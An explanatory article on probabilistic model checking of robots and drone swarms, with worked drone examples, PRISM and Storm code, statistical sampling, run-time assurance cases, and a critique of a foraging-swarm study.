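# Probabilistic verification of robot teams and drone swarms, before deployment and during operation

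## How a probabilistic model checker answers a question about robots

Probabilistic verification is a family of methods for working out how likely a system is to meet a requirement when its behaviour depends partly on chance. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system, including the probability of each thing that may go wrong, and states the requirement in a formal language. Software then computes the probability that the model meets the requirement. For a team of robots, the requirement might be that every parcel arrives before a deadline, or that the chance of two drones ever colliding stays below one in a million. The central technique, probabilistic model checking, accounts for every state the model can reach, including states that no test flight is likely to produce.

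Probabilistic model checking grew out of ordinary model checking, which settles yes-or-no questions such as whether a program can ever deadlock. Asking whether a robot can ever fail is less useful, because the answer is yes. Street, Mansouri and Lacerda (2023) give the reasons in a review of models for multi-robot systems. An action may not work, as when a gripper loses its grasp or someone has closed a door on the planned route. Sensors and radios are limited, so a robot may miss an object hidden behind another, and a message giving a teammate's position may never arrive. Durations vary, because a tyre slips on carpet or the weather turns. Robots also get in each other's way in corridors and at charging stations, which makes delays longer and harder to predict. Engineers can use trials and logs to put a number on each of these, and the useful question is then how often the whole mission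 succeeds given those numbers.

The first algorithms for probabilistic model checking date from the 1980s and were used to check randomised programs, which make random choices to break ties between identical processes. Network protocols came next, since they also rely on random choices (an Ethernet device waits a random time before it resends after a collision) and wireless links lose messages. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, sorted about 400 published applications by field and found a recent shift towards robots and autonomous systems. They connect it with a move from checking fixed designs to often having the tool compute the controller that best meets the requirement, which is roughly what a robot's planner needs.

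### One delivery drone, worked by hand

A drone carrying a parcel can be modeled in one-minute steps. In each step, it arrives with probability 0.28, fails with probability 0.02, or keeps flying with probability 0.70. The states "delivered" and "failed" are final.

This is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC): a set of states and, for every pair of states, a fixed probability P(s, s′) of moving from s to s′ in one step, where the probabilities out of each state add up to 1. The probability of any particular history is the product of its steps:

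P(s₀ s₁ … sₙ) = P(s₀, s₁) × P(s₁, s₂) × … × P(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)

The drone delivers in exactly the third minute with probability 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.28 = 0.137. Adding the probabilities for the first and second minutes gives the probability of delivery within three minutes, 0.28 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49) = 0.613. With no deadline, the sum has infinitely many terms, but a simple equation gives its value. Let x be the probability that a flying drone eventually delivers. In the next minute it delivers with probability 0.28 or keeps flying with probability 0.70, in which case its probability of eventually delivering is still x. So x = 0.28 + 0.70x, which gives x = 0.28/0.30 = 0.933.

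A continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) replaces the one-minute time steps with a random, exponentially distributed delay before each event, which suits failures and arrivals that don't follow a schedule.

The requirement needs a form as exact as the model's. The usual one is PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic, in which "the parcel arrives within three steps with probability at least 0.9" reads

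P≥0.9 [ F≤3 delivered ]

where F stands for "eventually" and the small 3 sets the deadline. The drone violates this requirement, at 0.613. It satisfies P≥0.9 [ F delivered ], at 0.933. PCTL can also ask for one thing to hold until another happens: P≥0.9 [ ¬hazard U goal ] requires the robot to reach its goal, with probability at least 0.9, without entering a hazard on the way.

The chain assumes that what happens in the next minute depends only on the current state, so a drone that has flown for half an hour is exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just taken off. This is unrealistic because batteries drain during flight. Adding the battery's charge level to the state lets the chance of failure depend on it. With 20 charge levels, "flying" becomes 20 states and the model grows from 3 states to 22. Most improvements in realism add states in this way.

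### Choices and policies

The drone so far has no decisions to make. Suppose it can also hurry: it then arrives with probability 0.50 each minute and fails with probability 0.05, and otherwise flies on. A model with such choices is a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state s some set of actions is available, and each action a has its own probabilities δ(s, a)(s′) for the next state. A policy σ is a rule for choosing among the actions. In the simplest case it assigns one action to each state, and once it is fixed the choices disappear and an ordinary Markov chain remains:

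P_σ(s, s′) = δ(s, σ(s))(s′)

The best achievable probability of reaching a target then obeys a version of the drone's equation with a maximum in it. For every state s outside the target,

x(s) = max over a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′), summed over all s′

with x = 1 in the target and x = 0 wherever the target is out of reach.

If v is the chance of success for a drone still aloft after this minute, cruising succeeds with probability 0.28 + 0.70v and hurrying with probability 0.50 + 0.45v, so cruising is better exactly when v exceeds 0.88. Without a deadline, the drone should always cruise, which succeeds with probability 0.933, compared with 0.909 for always hurrying. With three minutes left, it should hurry throughout, which raises the chance of delivery in time to 0.826, from 0.613 for always cruising. With six minutes left, it should cruise for the first minute and then hurry. The best policy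 therefore depends on the time left as well as the state. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, show the same effect with a robot on a grid of six cells. In one cell, the robot should move east if it arrives after one step and west if it arrives after two, because there is then too little time for the longer route.

Over an MDP, a PCTL requirement must hold for every policy. In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022), P≥0.8 [ F≤10 goal ] means that the robot reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8, whatever choices it makes. This interpretation is appropriate when the choices represent something outside the designer's control, such as the order in which messages arrive. If the other party has aims of its own, the model becomes a stochastic game. When the choices belong to the robot, the designer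 instead asks for the policy that maximises the probability, and the checker returns both that policy and the maximum probability.

An MDP policy requires the robot to always know which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, the policy can depend only on sensor readings. Verification then becomes undecidable in general, so tools compute upper and lower bounds.

### Several drones

Five drones that have nothing to do with each other need no new model. All five eventually deliver with probability 0.933⁵, about 0.71.

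Suppose two drones share a landing pad that takes one arrival per minute, so that if both are ready to land in the same minute, one must keep flying. The chance that both deliver within three minutes is 0.288, not the 0.376 obtained by multiplying their separate probabilities. Calculating this requires tracking the drones together. In each minute the pair is in one of nine combined states, and the shared pad changes which state comes next when both would land. Without a deadline, sharing the pad lowers the chance that both deliver only from 0.871 to 0.861, since the waiting drone usually lands a little later. If the drones instead collide whenever they arrive together, that chance falls to 0.717.

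Multiplying the drones' individual probabilities can also give too low a result. If every failure came from a storm that brought down the entire fleet, all five drones would deliver with probability 0.933, because they would succeed or fail together. The figures for a single drone are not enough to determine which of these cases applies.

Robots that share airspace, chargers or weather therefore need a joint model, which records the state of every robot at once. The number of joint states is the product of the number of states each robot has. Three-state drones give 9 joint states for a pair, 243 for five, and 3¹⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, for a hundred. The number grows faster when each robot has more states. Ten robots with 100 states each have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states, and storing one byte for each would take a hundred million terabytes. This growth is called state explosion. For comparison,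 Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10¹⁰ states as a success for methods that exploit regularity in a model.

If the 100 drones are identical and only the number flying, delivered or failed matters, three counts that add up to 100 describe the whole fleet. There are 102 × 101 / 2 = 5,151 such triples. Population models use this smaller set of states, and counter abstraction also drops the exact counts to cover swarms of every size. Neither method helps much in checking whether drone 17 and drone 42 will meet in a particular corridor.

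### What PRISM and Storm compute

Two open-source tools do much of this work. Development of PRISM began in Birmingham in 1998 and the first public release came in 2001, according to a conference presentation of PRISM (2024); the current version of PRISM, 4.11, dates from 9 October 2026. Storm became open source in 2017. Engineers describe the model in a short text, and Storm accepts PRISM's language too. The delivery drone looks like this:

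```
dtmc
module drone
  s : [0..2] init 0;  // 0 flying, 1 delivered, 2 failed
  [minute] s=0 -> 0.28:(s'=1) + 0.02:(s'=2) + 0.70:(s'=0);
  [minute] s>0 -> true;
endmodule
```

The query `P=? [ F<=3 s=1 ]` returns 0.613. One more line copies the module for a second drone, and the shared label `minute` makes the two advance together. A hundred drones need only about a hundred lines, so the length of the code doesn't show how much computation the check requires.

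*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The tool starts from the initial state, generates every possible successor under every action, keeps the new ones, and repeats until there are no more. It then solves one equation per state, of the kind written out above for the drone. The paper's running example is a children's board game in which the players roll a die to gather fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The full game has about 22,500 states, and with the best play the players win with probability 0.6314. The tool can also extract the policy that achieves this probability.

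For a Markov chain the equations are linear, and a textbook method would solve them exactly. On large models, though, the tools mostly use iterative methods. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) report in *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* that most entrants in tool competitions rely on variants of value iteration. This method starts with 0 for every undecided state and applies the equations repeatedly. For the drone it gives 0.28, 0.476, 0.613, 0.709 and so on, approaching 0.933 without reaching it. The tool has to stop somewhere, but stopping when the numbers hardly change is unsafe. If the same drone is modelled in steps of a millionth of a minute, with probabilities scaled down to match, the first step changes the answer by only 0.00000028. A tool that stops at changes below one in a million would halt there and report a delivery probability of almost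 zero.

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) bounds the error by also computing the probability that the outcome is still open after k steps. For the drone after three minutes, that probability is 0.7³ = 0.343, so the true answer lies between 0.613 and 0.956. After 40 minutes the gap is below a millionth. Storm can also calculate in exact fractions, as Hensel, Junges and colleagues explain in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020). The precision setting matters in practice, because when Volk and colleagues loosened it in Storm from the default of 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, the computed winning probability was 0.58 instead of 0.63.

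The tools also limit state explosion by compressing the model. The board game has 44,954 transitions, which Storm can store as a decision diagram (a graph that keeps repeated patterns only once) with 946 nodes. Merging states that behave identically removes 95% of the game's states. Both methods save more on regular models, and a model of robots in a cluttered building is less regular than a board game.

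None of this addresses the larger source of error, which is the input probabilities. Volk and colleagues let each face of the die come up with any probability between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6. The chance of winning then ranges from 0.43 to 0.80, and they observe that this small change matters far more than how well the players choose. The drone example is similarly sensitive. If the failure probability per minute is 0.04 instead of 0.02, and the probability of flying on is reduced by the same amount, one drone delivers with probability 0.875, and the probability that all five deliver falls from 0.71 to 0.51. Estimating a 2% failure rate to within two percentage points takes a fair number of flights, and few teams have flown that many in the conditions that matter.

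### Sampling runs instead

When the joint model is too large to build, there is another way: simulate the mission many times and count successes. The name for this is statistical model checking. PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking* page describes how the tool draws random runs straight from the model's text without ever constructing the states. To be within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it suffices to take

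N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence that means 18,445 runs. The number of robots does not appear in the formula, although each run takes longer with more of them. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend a sharper method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee.

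The guarantee allows one answer in twenty to be wrong by more than the stated margin. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of existing tools and found that, of ten that let the user set a precision in advance, only two used a sound method, meaning one that provably meets its stated guarantee. They put sound methods into their own tool, modes. PRISM offers the formula above as an option, but by default it estimates probabilities with a different method that the survey classes as unsound.

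Choices are also a problem, because a random run through an MDP is not well defined until someone fixes a policy. Without one, PRISM displays a warning and picks among the actions at random. For the drone that can cruise or hurry, this gives an eventual delivery probability of 0.918, between the worst case (0.909) and the best (0.933).

The serious weakness of sampling is rare events, and the events that matter most for robots are rare. Suppose a collision happens in one mission in a million. There is a 98% chance that 18,445 simulated missions will include no collision, and the resulting estimate, that the probability is at most about 0.01, is true but too loose to be useful. It takes about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one collision, and some 400 million to estimate the probability to within a tenth of its value. Budde and colleagues give an example in which a large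 reward sits on a rarely taken path. With batches of 500 runs, a standard interval meant to contain the true average 95% of the time did so only about 39% of the time, because most batches never took the path. Street and colleagues conclude that sampling can be unsuitable for safety-critical systems for this reason.

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) notes that exhaustive checking is limited by state explosion, not by the rarity of events. Importance sampling and importance splitting make rare events more frequent in simulation. Importance sampling raises the probability of the bad event in the model and corrects for this afterwards. Importance splitting breaks the path to the event into stages. Suppose one mission in a hundred brings two drones into the same corridor, one in a hundred of those becomes a near miss, and one in a hundred near misses becomes a collision.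 Splitting then needs about 115,000 runs per stage to reach the precision for which plain sampling needs some 400 million runs. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) warns that with too few stages most runs end before reaching the target, while too many slow the simulation down. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) deals with failures that depend on several timers running out in an unlucky order, where the visible state of the system gives little hint of how close the failure is.

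### Before deployment and during operation

Design-time verification takes place before the robots go out, so the engineer has hours or days of computing time and can examine every policy and every reachable state. The result informs decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how many drones to buy or whether to fly at all. The model's probabilities come from earlier trials, manufacturers' data or somebody's judgement. The answer is an average over all the missions the model covers, such as "all five parcels arrive with probability 0.71".

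Run-time verification repeats the calculation while the system operates, using data from the current mission. Suppose that after two minutes, three drones have delivered and two are still flying. The chance that all five eventually deliver is now 0.933², or 0.87, while the chance that all five meet the three-minute deadline is down to 0.28², or 0.08. If one drone's motor is running hot and its estimated failure rate rises to 0.05 a minute, its own chance of eventually delivering drops to 0.28/0.33 = 0.85. The calculation must finish within seconds, perhaps on a small on-board computer, but it covers fewer possibilities because the mission so far has ruled out many of them. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker describe a project that kept mobile robots working in offices and care homes for long periods, with model checking running repeatedly inside the control software as the map changed. Some of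 the calculation can also be done at design time. With arrival rate a and failure rate f, a drone eventually delivers with probability a/(a + f), and a robot that stores this formula only has to fill in the latest estimates. Such formulas grow quickly for larger models, and Volk and colleagues found that the one for a reduced version of their board game, with just 90 states, was already very large.

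## One inspection robot, checked before and during its mission

A wheeled robot patrols a nuclear storage site, measuring radiation at four waypoints and sending each reading to a remote station. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) shows what an engineer can establish about this robot before it sets off, and how the results can support the safety argument a regulator reads. The scenario is illustrative, and the model is small enough to solve by hand.

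The robot has to visit the waypoints in a fixed order, keep out of no-go zones such as known radiation hot spots, and abandon the mission if its battery runs low. A safety wrapper, a small controller with three modes, sits between the navigation software and the motors. In Patrol, the robot drives at full speed. A warning-level reading switches the wrapper to Caution, which slows the robot and ignores the operator's commands. A critical reading switches it to Emergency Retrieval, in which the robot stops and waits for someone to fetch it. The wrapper follows fixed rules, unlike the shields on some drones, which estimate risk before they override an action.

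### The model and one run

The model is a discrete-time Markov chain in PRISM's language, with two modules. The navigation module tracks the robot's position, battery charge and latest reading, and the wrapper module tracks the mode and speed. With the constants filled in, the command for a move in Patrol is:

```
[] loc<4 & batt>=30 & sw=0 ->
     0.01   : (loc'=5)     & (batt'=batt-20)
   + 0.0198 : (loc'=loc+1) & (batt'=batt-20) & (rad'=2)
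   + 0.0792 : (loc'=loc+1) & (batt'=batt-20) & (rad'=1)
   + 0.891  : (loc'=loc+1) & (batt'=batt-20) & (rad'=0);
```

Position 5 is a forbidden zone, and position 4 is the end of a successful mission. Each move has a 1% chance of taking the robot into a forbidden zone. Otherwise the robot arrives and takes a new reading, which is safe 90% of the time, warning-level 8% and critical 2%. A move in Caution works the same way but uses 10 points of battery instead of 20.

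Suppose the robot leaves the first waypoint with a full battery and gets a warning-level reading at the second. It has 80% of its charge left, and the wrapper switches to Caution. The next readings are safe, but the code has no transition from Caution back to Patrol, so the robot makes the remaining three moves slowly and finishes with 50% charge. If the wrapper always reacts before the next move, this run has probability 0.0792 × 0.891 × 0.891 × 0.99 = 0.062.

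### What the checks establish

Abeywickrama and colleagues list 17 properties, of which 11 concern the mission, such as its probability of success, and six concern the wrapper. The mission succeeds if the robot makes four moves without entering a forbidden zone and its first three readings are not critical. The fourth reading comes too late to affect the outcome. The probability of success is therefore 0.99⁴ × 0.98³ = 0.904.

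That calculation again assumes that the wrapper reacts before the robot moves on, but the published code does not ensure this. According to PRISM's manual, modules act together only through commands that share a label. The code labels neither the moves nor the mode switches, so in a Markov chain PRISM picks one of the available commands at random, with equal probability. After a critical reading, the robot is therefore as likely to drive on as to stop. If it drives on, the next reading overwrites the critical one.

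| Outcome | Wrapper always reacts first | Order picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Mission succeeds | 0.904 | 0.932 |
| Robot enters a forbidden zone | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Wrapper halts the robot before the end | 0.058 | 0.029 |
| Battery falls below 30% at some point | 0.707 | 0.832 |

The mission succeeds more often in the right-hand column because the wrapper misses half of the critical readings. An engineer who compared only success probabilities would choose the worse wrapper. The battery figures are less worrying than they look because the charge falls below 30% only on the fourth move, when the mission is over. The rule that aborts the mission at that level therefore never takes effect in this model.

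Several of the formulas do not match their descriptions. One property is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution, and its formula is

P≥1 [ F (rad=1 & sw=1) ]

This formula requires every mission to encounter warning-level radiation at some point. In 63% of missions all four readings are safe, so the formula is false however well the wrapper works. Another property forbids operator input outside Patrol, but the variable that records operator input never resets, so a legitimate command in Patrol followed by a warning counts as a violation. The probability of finishing within five navigation steps is about 0.05 because PRISM also counts operator commands as steps. The expected number of moves before the mission ends is infinite because a halted robot never reaches any of the listed end states, and PRISM defines the expectation as infinite in that case. All of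 these errors are easy to fix, but PRISM cannot detect them because it evaluates each formula as written.

Three of the wrapper properties hold in every reachable state: full speed in Patrol, reduced speed in Caution and a complete stop in Emergency Retrieval.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also model the wrapper's logic without probabilities in RoboChart, a modelling language for robot control software. The checker FDR4 confirmed that this model, which has 209 states, is deterministic and cannot deadlock. A further assertion requires the matching speed command promptly after each radiation reading, whereas a prompt reaction is only probabilistic in the PRISM code.

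### From results to an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, where a claim at the top branches into narrower claims until each one is supported by a piece of evidence. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the software of a heating system. The claim that the software is safe at all times splits into a claim about the control function, supported by simulation, a claim about the monitoring function, supported by testing, and a claim that the two functions are independent, supported by a formal proof.

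For the inspection robot, a plug-in called PRISM2GSN builds part of this argument automatically. Whenever an engineer saves the file of properties, the plug-in runs PRISM and writes one claim per property, with the formula as context and the result as evidence. It also writes a parent claim that the system satisfies all the properties. Engineers still link the RoboChart results by hand.

A result such as "the robot avoids forbidden zones with probability 0.96" supports a claim about the model. It supports a claim about safety only if someone decides that 0.96 is enough, and the mission properties contain no such threshold. At 0.96, the robot enters a forbidden zone on about one patrol in 26, which few operators of a nuclear site would accept. Other claims depend on conditions that can't be settled before deployment, such as the radiation sensor staying within its assumed error. Abeywickrama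 and colleagues mark these claims as deferred and attach a condition for a monitor to check during the mission. They also propose giving each claim a confidence score and reopening it for review if the score drops below a threshold such as 0.95.

The monitors and the tools for revising the case after a software update are future work. The case study follows principles that the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published jointly in 2024, but *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings as an open problem.

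### ENTRUST, which updates the case during the mission

Calinescu and colleagues had already automated the run-time part in simulation in 2017. Their method, ENTRUST, is for software that reconfigures itself as conditions change. Before deployment, engineers verify whatever does not depend on those conditions and leave gaps in the assurance case for the rest. After deployment, the software fills those gaps with new verification results each time it reconfigures.

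The main example is an underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the water. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres and use at most 120 joules on them. Among the configurations that meet both requirements, it must choose the one that scores best on a formula weighing energy against speed. If it finds no suitable configuration within two seconds, it must stop. The engineers could prove in advance that the vehicle would obey the stopping rule in every configuration, but the other requirements depend on how fast the sensors are working at the time.

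In one test the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on when sensor 3 slowed from four measurements a second to one. The software checked 147 combinations of speed and active sensors, switched to sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second, and put the new results into the assurance case. With the old configuration, the vehicle would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. A full round of checks took under 1.5 seconds on a laptop. The time grows exponentially with the number of sensors, and Calinescu and colleagues put the practical limit in the hundreds of configurations. Related methods spread the checking over several vehicles. ENTRUST assumes that the vehicle's other software and the requirements themselves are correct.

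### Where the probabilities come from

The inspection robot's probabilities are constants at the top of the code. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, show how to learn such numbers from missions. The starting point is a standard Bayesian estimate. Suppose an engineer's initial guess for a probability is p₀ and the engineer trusts it as much as n₀ observations. If the event then happens k times in n opportunities, the new estimate is

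(n₀ × p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

Few engineers can justify exact values for p₀ and n₀, so Zhao and colleagues use a range for each and compute the lowest and highest estimates across all combinations.

Suppose we guess that the inspection robot has a chance between 0.005 and 0.02 of entering a forbidden zone on each move, and give this guess as much weight as 100 to 300 observed moves. If the wrapper always reacts first, the probability of mission success is then between 0.868 and 0.923 instead of exactly 0.904. After 1,000 moves with 10 entries, the range for the chance per move narrows to between 0.0088 and 0.0123, and the range for the probability of success to between 0.896 and 0.908. If the robot instead enters a forbidden zone 8 times in its first 100 moves, the observed rate of 0.08 is far outside the original guess. The range for the chance per move then widens to between 0.024 and 0.05,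 and the probability of success is between 0.767 and 0.855. The range is designed to widen in this case so that the operator can see that the data disagree with the original guess.

An interval Markov chain has ranges in place of exact probabilities. PRISM now supports these chains directly, so the engineer can replace 0.01 in the code with `[0.005,0.02]` and give ranges for the other outcomes too. The analysis lets each state take its own worst value within the range, so the computed bounds can be wider than necessary when one unknown quantity governs several states.

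Zhao and colleagues tried their method on a simulated underwater vehicle that searches for a valve panel and turns the valves, sometimes in muddy water. From 49 simulated missions, they estimated that the probability of completing the next one was between 0.857 and 0.961. They had set the true transition probabilities in the simulation, so the learned ranges can be compared with the true values. The range for one search step was 0.047 to 0.062, which contains the true value of 0.05. For one rare transition, the true value of 0.001 fell below the learned range of 0.0014 to 0.0032.

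Catastrophic failures need separate treatment, because engineers who see one usually redesign the robot, and the data that remain contain none. An ordinary estimate from such data is too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues ask only how confident the assessor is that the failure is impossible, call this θ, and assume the worst about everything else. After n opportunities without a failure, the estimated probability is at most

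(1 − θ) / (θ(n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ

With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 opportunities this is about 4 in 100,000. With θ = 0.5 it is nine times higher.

During a mission the vehicle keeps updating the ranges and puts them into formulas that PRISM worked out beforehand. In the fiftieth simulated mission, the forecast grew less certain for the first 100 steps, while the vehicle searched for the panel, and more certain when it found the panel at step 101. If the water is much muddier than on earlier missions, the affected ranges keep widening. Zhao and colleagues argue that the method can even give a warning when the sensors fail to detect the mud. The vehicle then continues as if the search were normal, but it neither finds the panel nor detects poor visibility, and several ranges widen at once.

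*Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents ULTIMATE, a tool that automatically turns logs into probabilities and can link several models. In one example, a robotic arm helps a person put on a coat. ULTIMATE uses recorded times such as 47, 92 and 61 seconds to estimate how quickly the arm picks up the coat, then computes the probability of a successful pick-up within 90 seconds. A second model, which covers the dressing itself, uses that probability. The whole calculation, with four linked models, takes about three seconds. However, ULTIMATE's estimators return single values, and Zhao and colleagues warned in 2018 that errors in single values build up unseen during verification. Passing these values from one model to the next gives errors another place to build up.

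### How much a proof about guessed numbers is worth

The three speed rules hold whatever the radiation probabilities are, because the wrapper sets the mode and the speed in the same step. For the other properties, checking a range of values shows how much the result depends on the guessed probabilities. Doubling the risk of a forbidden zone from 0.01 to 0.02 per move lowers the probability of success only from 0.904 to 0.868, but it nearly doubles the probability of entering such a zone.

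Ranges cover only the numbers that the modeler treats as uncertain. The Patrol model, for example, fixes the battery use of a move at 20 percentage points. Raising it to 23 would change nothing, but raising it to 25 would lower the probability of success from 0.904 to 0.14. The robot would then have 25% left after three moves at full speed, and the rule against continuing below 30% would end the mission one move short. Only robots that had slowed down early because of a warning would finish.

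Updating during the mission also helps less with rare events. The inspection robot makes four moves per patrol, so it has a 96% chance of seeing no forbidden-zone entry, and the first one it sees is the accident the check was meant to prevent. The robot has to learn over many patrols in roughly constant conditions. For catastrophic failures, the estimate still depends mostly on θ, which is somebody's judgement.

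Better estimates do not help if the structure of the model is wrong. Zhao and colleagues name incomplete hazard analysis as a weakness of their own approach, since the model has no state for a danger that nobody listed. They add that a model with many unknowns may need more expert judgement and sensor data than anyone can supply. The inspection model treats each radiation reading as independent of the previous one and of earlier patrols, but radiation in a real store comes from objects that stay in place. If a strong source stands beside the second waypoint, the robot will stop there on every patrol, even though the model gives it a 90% chance of finishing.

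## A foraging swarm, modelled by counting robots

The inspection robot works alone, so its model needs only one position, one battery and one wrapper. A swarm is a large group of simple, usually identical robots that cooperate without a central controller, and a joint model of even a few dozen of them is too big to build. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2010) analyses swarms of up to 500 robots with a population model, which counts the robots in each state.

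The robots collect food items scattered over an arena and bring them back to a nest. Each item adds energy to the swarm, but searching uses energy, and a robot may find nothing. The designer wants to know whether the swarm gains or loses energy over time.

### Five states and their time-outs

Every robot runs the same state machine, simplified from an earlier foraging study by a robotics group in Bristol. A robot is always in one of five states:

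- Searching: in each time step the robot finds food with probability γf and starts grabbing it. After 50 steps without success it gives up and goes home.
- Grabbing: in each step the robot picks up the food with probability 0.8, loses sight of it with probability 0.1 (because another robot got there first, for example) and goes back to searching, or tries again. After 50 steps it gives up and goes home.
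- Depositing: the robot takes 50 steps to carry the food to the nest, and then rests.
- Homing: the robot takes 50 steps to return without food, and then rests.
- Resting: the robot waits 50 steps and then goes searching again.

The main unknown is γf, which depends on how much food there is.

### From a hundred machines to five counters

There are about 4.6 million ways to divide a hundred robots among the five states, which PRISM can handle. The time-outs make the model too large for PRISM, because it must also track how long each robot has been in its state. Five states with 50 possible durations each make 250 combinations, and there are some 10⁸⁹ ways to divide a hundred robots among those.

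Konur and colleagues therefore went a step further and replaced chance with averages. If 100 robots are searching and each finds food with probability 0.6, their model moves exactly 60 of them to grabbing. A set of difference equations, which compute the next step's counts from the current ones, does this for all five states. The 2010 paper leaves the equations out for lack of space, but the state machine implies that the one for searching robots looks roughly like this:

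N_s(t+1) = N_s(t) − γf · N_s(t) + γl · N_g(t) + (robots that finish resting) − (robots that give up searching)

Here N_s and N_g are the numbers of robots searching and grabbing, and γl is the 0.1 chance of losing sight of the food. The swarm's energy follows from the same counts:

E(t+1) = E(t) + 250 · D(t) − 50 · N_s(t) − 50 · N_g(t) − 2 · N_r(t) − 4 · N_h(t)

D(t) is the number of robots that have just finished depositing, and N_r and N_h are the numbers resting and homing. The 250 units per item already allow for the cost of carrying it. The swarm starts with 2,000,000 units. With 100 robots and γf = 0.6, the first steps are:

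| Step | Searching | Grabbing | Depositing | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 1,995,000 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 | 48 | 1,990,000 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 72 | 1,987,400 |

In the last step, 13.2 of the 22 searching robots are expected to find food, and the model rounds this to 13. The energy keeps falling until the first 48 robots reach the nest, 50 steps after they set off, and add 12,000 units.

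For a large swarm, the average is a fair approximation. Of 100 searching robots, about 60 find food in one step, give or take 5. Of eight robots, about 4.8 do, give or take 1.4, which is a much larger fraction. Rounding also causes larger errors in small groups. If four robots are searching and γf is 0.1, the model calculates that 0.4 of a robot finds food and rounds that to zero, in this step and every later one, although each robot would have a 99.5% chance of finding food before its time-out.

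### What the checker returned

Konur and colleagues first used PRISM to simulate 100 robots with different fixed values of γf. The swarm lost energy when γf was below about 0.5 and gained energy when it was above. They then asked PRISM for the probability that the energy stays at or above its initial level from time 2,000 until time 10,000:

P=? [ (t < 2000 | E ≥ E₀) U t = 10000 ]

They varied γf from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and the number of robots from 100 to 500. PRISM returned 0.59.

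In a second scenario the food runs out gradually, with γf starting at 1.0 and dropping by 0.1 every 1,000 seconds. PRISM confirmed that swarms of 100 to 500 robots never fall below 1,900,000 units. Konur and colleagues also used PRISM to calculate the probability that a swarm that once exceeds 3,000,000 units will still be above that level at the end, and got 0.31.

A third version drops the fixed rest. In each step, a resting robot goes out again with probability

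γs = (λ · D(t) − H(t)) / N

where H(t) is the number of robots that have just come home without food, N is the size of the swarm and λ sets how strongly success encourages more searching. Konur and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1.5 and the swarm from 100 to 200 robots, and asked whether at least ten robots would always be searching after time 2,000. The answer was 0.99.

### What 0.59 measures

Once γf and the number of robots are fixed, the equations contain nothing random. A swarm of 100 robots with γf = 0.6 goes through exactly the same counts every time, so its probability of meeting the requirement is either 0 or 1. The 59% figure is therefore not the chance that a given swarm keeps its energy up.

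What does vary is the setting. There are 101 values of γf and 401 swarm sizes, which make 40,501 combinations. The most likely explanation is that the model picks one of these at random at the start, and that 59% of them meet the requirement. The tool's documentation is consistent with this. According to PRISM's *Property Specification / Syntax And Semantics* page, a model with several starting states gives a range of probabilities and not a single one. Here the range would run from 0 to 1, so a single 0.59 suggests a random draw inside the model. (The page describes the current version, and the 2010 version may have worked differently.)

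The 0.31 also seems to be a share of swarm sizes. All swarms in that scenario face the same decline in food, so only their size differs, and 31% of the 401 sizes is about 124. Larger swarms collect more, so these are presumably the swarms of about 377 robots or more. Knowing to send at least 377 robots is useful, but it is quite different from knowing that a swarm has a 31% chance of success. The formula also differs from its description, because it counts a swarm that never reaches 3,000,000 units as a failure, although the question was only about swarms that do.

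The numbers do not fit perfectly, however. If every swarm broke even at γf = 0.5, about half of the settings would pass, so getting 0.59 would require a cut-off near 0.41. The published figures allow a rough check by hand. One grab in nine fails because the robot loses sight of the food, so a robot must find 1.125 items for each one it brings home. Searching and grabbing use 56.25/γf + 62.5 units per delivered item, and the remaining steps use 100. Since an item is worth 250 units, the swarm should break even at γf = 56.25/87.5 = 0.64. By the same arithmetic, 100 robots would finish the declining-food scenario with about 1.3 million units, far below the lower bound that PRISM confirmed. Rounding may explain part of these gaps, but the model that PRISM ran probably differs from its description.

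The 0.99 is even harder to interpret. Under the rule for γs, each robot that delivers food sends at most λ robots back out on average. When λ is below 1, as it is for two-thirds of the values, fewer robots leave the nest than return to it, so the number searching should fall. Konur and colleagues take the 0.99 to mean that at least ten robots are searching at "almost all time points", which is neither a share of settings nor a risk to one mission.

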